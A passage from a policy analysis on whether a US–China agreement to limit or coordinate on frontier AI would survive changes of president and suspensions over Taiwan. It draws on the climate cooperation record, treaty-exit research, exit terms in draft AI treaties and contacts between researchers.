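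After a country left a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. Non-members did not react. Schmidt's explanation is that members experienced the broken commitment themselves, while other countries only heard about it. The effect was larger when the exit attracted more public attention. It extended to agreements on other subjects after exits from security and economic treaties, where members lose something directly, but not after exits from environmental treaties, where the losses are spread over many countries and years.

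China was a member of the Paris Agreement, and the US withdrawal was one of the most widely reported treaty exits, so this research would predict some damage to later climate cooperation. Chinese negotiators raised the withdrawal with Kerry in 2021 and 2023. But they also agreed to two joint statements in 2021, and the talks went from no meetings to 35 in a year once Biden wanted them. An 8% loss is small compared with swings of that size, which resulted from changes of US president.

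Some of the damage may last even when the president changes. A survey study by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, finds that American polarization lowers foreign trust in the United States whichever party is in power. Withdrawal can also make rejoining politically harder at home. Good Authority reports that Republican support for the Paris Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower just after Trump announced the second withdrawal than earlier that month. The survey did not follow people long enough to show whether the drop lasted.

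None of these studies covers the kind of interruption that takes up most of the US–China record. They count alliances, treaties and memberships, which have official beginnings and ends. Schmidt leaves out informal agreements because outsiders can't reliably observe when states enter or leave them. So there is no base rate for how often governments suspend talks, or for how long, and the US–China record is too short to supply one. Trump ordered both withdrawals and Xi was in power for both suspensions, so it is impossible to separate the countries' habits from their leaders'.

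## How exposed a two-power AI agreement would be

The case for expecting an AI agreement between the United States and China to be as fragile as their climate cooperation runs as follows:

1. Changes of government in Washington and disputes over Taiwan will keep happening.
2. An AI agreement would probably take the same legal form as the climate commitments, so either government could drop it easily.
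3. AI is closer than climate to the centre of the two countries' rivalry.
4. An AI agreement would therefore be at least as exposed as climate cooperation was.

The shocks are likely to recur. In under ten years, Washington has twice reversed its climate policy and Beijing has twice suspended talks because of Taiwan. The next two US presidential elections are in 2028 and 2032, and neither government has changed its position on Taiwan. The main reason for doubt is that Trump and Xi were responsible for all four breaks, so their successors may behave differently. A new leader in Beijing could also reverse China's position.

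Whether an AI agreement would have the same legal form depends on what it does. An incident channel needs no more than the two parallel announcements of September 2026. A limit on AI development would have to bind private companies, which a president could hardly do under existing law. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. Members would also have to change their laws to ban and punish some kinds of AI research. Obama's negotiators wrote the Paris Agreement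 so that the United States could join without a new law, but a treaty like this one would need new laws. A serious limit would therefore probably have more domestic law behind it than the Paris Agreement had, and would be much harder to get.

AI is closer to the rivalry than climate is. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using, AsiaOne reported. An AI agreement wouldn't necessarily break more easily, though. Countries leave security agreements less often than environmental ones, and when China stopped the nuclear talks in 2024, it left the military channels open. But the military channels that China cut in 2022 took the longest to return. Rivalry makes an AI agreement harder to reach, but it is unclear from the record whether it would also make one shorter-lived.

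### Reasons to expect AI talks to last longer

Trump, who twice withdrew the US from the Paris Agreement, also set up the 2026 AI dialogue with China. He opposes climate policy itself, and can do so while still wanting to talk to China about AI. The risk that a change of government will end the AI talks is therefore low until January 2029. But his support is uneven. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes officials discussing safeguards with Beijing while Trump publicly rejected such safeguards. The talks seem to depend a good deal on Bessent, and a Democratic president might see them as Trump's project.

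Concern about AI also crosses party lines in Washington, at least among recent administrations. Biden and Trump each agreed with Xi to hold talks. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) find considerable continuity between Trump's first administration, Biden's and Trump's second, including a limited willingness to negotiate with Beijing. They also compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents by April 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

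The rivalry has also continued under both parties. Trump's first administration began the chip controls in 2020 and Biden's expanded them four times, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. Climate once had support from both parties as well. George H. W. Bush, a Republican president, signed the climate convention in 1992, and no senator opposed it. Myrick's survey suggests that voters would judge an AI agreement partly by which party's president had made it. AI is probably less partisan than climate today, but this could change while an agreement is in force.

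A stronger reason for optimism is that each side gains directly from the other's warnings. When China cuts its emissions by a tonne, the United States gets only a small part of the benefit, because it is spread over the whole world. But if China warned Washington that a dangerous model had escaped from a laboratory, Washington could act on the warning. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on weaknesses the two countries share, such as cybersecurity. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who say the talks would also help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

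Charlie Andrade, an American student, argues in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) that mutual vulnerability makes a notification channel "self-enforcing". He also thinks rules on AI would be easier to apply than trade controls, because only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier, compared with tens of thousands of exporters.

But a warning benefits the government that receives it, while the one that sends it admits a failure and may reveal what its companies can do. Each government would therefore like to receive every warning but send few. The channel can work without outside enforcement only if a government that withholds warnings is likely to be found out and then stop receiving the other's. Beijing also has a reason to say less in the talks if they show Washington where China is vulnerable.

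Shared danger has not kept other channels open. China cancelled the maritime safety meetings in 2022 although both navies benefited from them. After the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined a request from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Both governments later restored military contacts. A common interest seems to make a channel worth reopening, but it does not guarantee that both governments will use it during a crisis.

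### What happens when one side stops

Climate policy survived the breaks in US–China cooperation mostly because each government acted separately and still had its own reasons to cut emissions when the other stopped cooperating. When Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, China had nothing to gain by abandoning its target.

Under a limit on AI development, each government would give up models that its companies and armed forces want, in return for the other doing the same. If one stopped complying, the other would get nothing for its restraint and might fall behind, so it would have a strong reason to stop too. An incident channel would be less exposed than a limit. It would be useless if either side stopped answering, but neither side gives up any AI capability by taking part, so one side's withdrawal would not force the other to change its plans.

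| | Climate targets | AI incident channel | Limit on AI development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What each side does | Cuts emissions for its own reasons | Warns the other of serious incidents | Holds back while the other does |
| What it loses if the other stops | Some influence over the other's targets | The other's warnings | Assurance that it is not falling behind |
| Its likely response | Carry on | Keep the line open and wait | Stop holding back |
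| A precedent | The joint announcement of 2014 | The maritime safety meetings | The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 |

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of five powers, including the United States, Britain and Japan. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, after a minimum period any member could give two years' notice without a reason, and the treaty would then end for everyone. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. By contrast, the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and no other country has followed.

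Some AI commitments are closer to climate commitments. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each has reason to keep humans in charge of its own weapons whatever the other does. Sun, in *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, bases his case for cooperation on such "parallel action" and proposes that the two countries start with AI and nuclear weapons, then bring in the other nuclear states. The principle of human control agreed in Lima would therefore probably survive a quarrel better than a limit on AI training would, though it also requires much less of both governments.

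How quickly a limit would collapse depends on what the two governments believe about superintelligence. If both think that nobody could control it, neither has a reason to race to build it, even after the other has left. Scher and colleagues hold this view and say that both sides would lose such a race. But if either government thinks the first to build it would keep control and gain a lasting advantage, one exit could end the agreement. The title of Trump's AI plan, "Winning the Race", suggests that his officials lean towards the second belief. Scher and colleagues do not rely on persuading every leader. They warn that if one country left to build superintelligence, others might follow, so they want high barriers to leaving.

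A limit that bound only the United States and China would also leave developers in other countries free to catch up. One estimate is that, without enforcement there, the next developer would do so in perhaps a couple of years.

### Eleven months against seven

China's suspension of climate cooperation lasted eleven months if it ended with Kerry's visit to Beijing. That was too short to change either country's emissions much, but it would be a long time in AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months.

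Suppose a limit broke down when the United States was seven months ahead of China in AI, and the United States then paused development for eleven months while China continued at its usual pace. China would catch up after seven months and finish four months ahead. If China paused instead and the United States continued, the American lead would grow to eighteen months. The actual gap would change less predictably, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down if American progress stopped. But a government that expected anything like this would not wait eleven months for the other side to return to the agreement.

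A country can suspend talks and still keep to agreed limits. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It refused inspections and stopped sharing data, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits until the treaty expired in 2026. The United States could tolerate the suspension for a while because large nuclear forces take years to build and satellites can detect much of the work.

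AI would allow less patience. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued during an eleven-month suspension, the number would fall by a factor of

*3^(11/12) ≈ 2.7*

After an eleven-month suspension, inspectors would have to look for computing clusters little more than a third as large as before. The draft treaty bans the research behind this trend, but nobody could properly check compliance while inspections were suspended.

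### An illustration with assumed numbers

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of interruption combine. The numbers are assumptions, not estimates. Suppose an agreement has to last eight years, a period with two US presidential elections. Each election has a 50% chance of bringing in a president who ends the agreement, and each year there is a 15% chance that China suspends it. If all these risks are independent, the chance of eight unbroken years is:

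*0.5² × 0.85⁸ = 0.25 × 0.27 ≈ 0.07*

| Assumption | Chance of eight unbroken years |
| --- | --- |
| Both risks as above | 7% |
| No risk from elections | 27% |
| No risk of suspension | 25% |
| Both risks halved | 30% |

Even if one country posed no risk, the agreement would have only about a one in four chance of lasting eight years. Halving the risk from both countries would do slightly better. A remedy aimed only at Beijing, or only at Washington, such as a Senate vote, would therefore leave the agreement likely to break within that time.

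The assumptions are not far from the climate record. Two of the last three US presidential elections led to a breakdown. In about ten years, China suspended climate talks once and nuclear talks once, which is 10% a year for either channel alone and 20% for the two together. But this record is short, and the arms control record is very different. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, was in force for almost 30 years and through eight US presidential elections. Under the assumed risks, the chance of it lasting that long would have been about 1 in 30,000.

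The ABM Treaty is only one case, chosen because it lasted. Still, its long life makes it unlikely that every agreement between rivals faces risks as high as those in the illustration. The treaty also had advantages that a limit on AI might lack. Neither side knew how to build a defence that could stop a large attack, satellites could spot big radar and missile sites, and there was no mass consumer market for missile defences.

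Eight years without a break is a strict test, but it may be the right one for a limit on AI, because a single break could start a race that neither side knew how to stop. It would be too strict for climate cooperation, where the two governments could stop talking for a year and lose little.

### What might protect an agreement

Approval by the US Senate is hard to get and would not reliably keep the United States in an agreement. The Senate approved the climate convention, but Trump is withdrawing from it. It approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, but George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice. A Senate vote shows that both Republicans and Democrats support an agreement when it starts, and it may let a later president rejoin without another vote. Congress could also ban withdrawal without its consent, as it has for NATO. The United States is still in NATO, although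 no court has tested the ban. Neither Senate approval nor such a ban would stop China from suspending its side of an agreement.

National law has lasted longer than presidential orders. Biden's order on AI survived for less than 15 months. China's suspension of climate talks did not affect the Inflation Reduction Act, and Congress did not cut back the act's tax credits for nearly three years. A law requiring American companies to test their models could similarly survive a quarrel with Beijing, but one that stopped them from building stronger models would be harder to keep once China had left the agreement. Congress would probably insist on a clause releasing the companies in that case, which would make the law depend on China's conduct.

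Notice periods have delayed a country's formal exit from a treaty without making it keep pursuing the treaty's aims. The United States remained in the Paris Agreement for 41 months after Trump first announced its withdrawal, but he said that day that it would stop carrying out its target. A notice period in an AI agreement would be much more useful if inspectors could check during that time whether the departing country was still complying. It would not help against a suspension, which takes effect immediately.

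Having many members helped the Paris Agreement when the United States left, because nearly 200 countries had their own reasons to stay. It would do less for a limit on AI if one power left and the only country able to match it no longer had a reason to hold back. What the extra members supply would matter more than their number. The Netherlands makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Members like these could stop supplying a country that left. But Taiwan would be among the hardest to include, because Beijing does not accept it as a state.

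The two governments could also declare the AI channel exempt from their other disputes. Kerry tried this for climate, and Beijing rejected the idea from the start. The channels that did survive a quarrel, such as the military ones in 2024 and the arms talks of 1972, were useful to the government that might have closed them. A written exemption would therefore add little unless Beijing wanted the channel for itself. Washington also chooses which subjects to keep separate. Chip controls stayed out of the New York talks in September (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), although Chinese officials had objected to them in Geneva. China has little reason to protect a channel that leaves out the subject it cares about most.

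Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an AI crisis begins. This is sensible, since officials who have never used a channel may misread the first message. But a habit takes years to form, and the climate channel was working for about 29% of the time after January 2017. If the AI channel were open for the same share of the time and incidents came at random, about seven in ten would happen while it was closed. The true figure could be higher, because a serious incident might itself cause the quarrel that closes the channel.

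### Exit terms in two proposals

Two proposals for limiting AI development deal directly with how a country could leave.

| | Scher and colleagues | *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible extension of 2 |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events that threaten the country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
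| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| What the leaver gives up | Its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment | Mainly its reputation |
| What the others can do | Sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes if it pursues superintelligence | Sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council |

The notice periods differ because they protect different countries. The four-month period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to compete and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. About 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods longer than four months. The twelve months in the draft treaty protect the countries that stay, by giving them time to make sure the leaver can no longer build dangerous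 AI.

The requirement to surrender chips is the largest difference from the Paris Agreement, which lets a country leave without giving a reason or losing anything. It is also the least credible term, because a government that had decided to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over the equipment it needed, and forcing the United States or China to do so could mean war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and that the sanctions that followed did not stop its nuclear programme.

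They also list stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences, or the two governments could put their main data centres in third countries. Under any of these, a country that left the agreement could lose computing power without a military attack. But a government that can switch off its rival's chips can also threaten to do so in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, so such safeguards could create a new and very powerful kind of issue linkage. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that countries left with too little freedom are more likely to break the rules.

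Such a treaty may be more likely to fail through blocked inspections than through withdrawal. Under the draft, inspectors could visit a suspected secret site only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block these inspections without giving notice or surrendering any chips. Each side would still have its satellites and spies, and the draft encourages both to run their own checks. But China's suspensions in 2022 and 2024 also stopped cooperation without a formal withdrawal, and the draft's exit article has no rule for such breaks.

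### Contacts between researchers

Scientists can sometimes keep working together when their governments have stopped talking. American and Chinese AI researchers collaborate with each other more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues recommend joint work on shared protocols and on methods of verifying AI agreements, because it carries less risk of leaking secrets or making dangerous systems stronger. Better verification would also address one of the main weaknesses of any agreed limit on AI. But their figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so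 they don't show how these ties fared after Trump returned to office.

Yaqi Li, a recent international relations graduate, argues in the China Focus student essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) that research cooperation on AI governance "intensified" under Trump's second administration, while climate and arms-control channels broke down. He credits private funding, risks shared by both countries, and personal networks independent of either government.

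His main example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University, which he says has held twelve rounds and survived two changes of US president. The sources he cites for this date from 2024, before the second change, so they can't show that the dialogue continued after it. He has better evidence for other contacts:

- In July 2025 leading AI scientists from both countries met in Shanghai to discuss deception by AI systems.
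- The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities published in mid-2025, had 88 signatories from 11 countries.
- Brookings and Tsinghua updated their joint glossary of AI terms in January 2026.
- Researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026.

These examples support the claim that contacts survived, but not that they grew, because Li gives no count from before 2025. His contrast with climate is also uneven because he compares unofficial contacts on AI with official talks on climate. Unofficial climate cooperation continued too, through universities and California. In both fields, the contacts that didn't need Washington's approval were the most likely to last.

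Li admits that the research rarely reaches American policymakers, but the new dialogue could help it do so. Stephen Orlins, president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, hoped in October 2026 that the two governments would involve experts (Peng and Zhang, 2026, *Beyond political cycles*). The glossary could be useful immediately because it sets out American and Chinese definitions side by side, and the two governments have not even agreed whether their channel is for "AI incidents" or "SI incidents".
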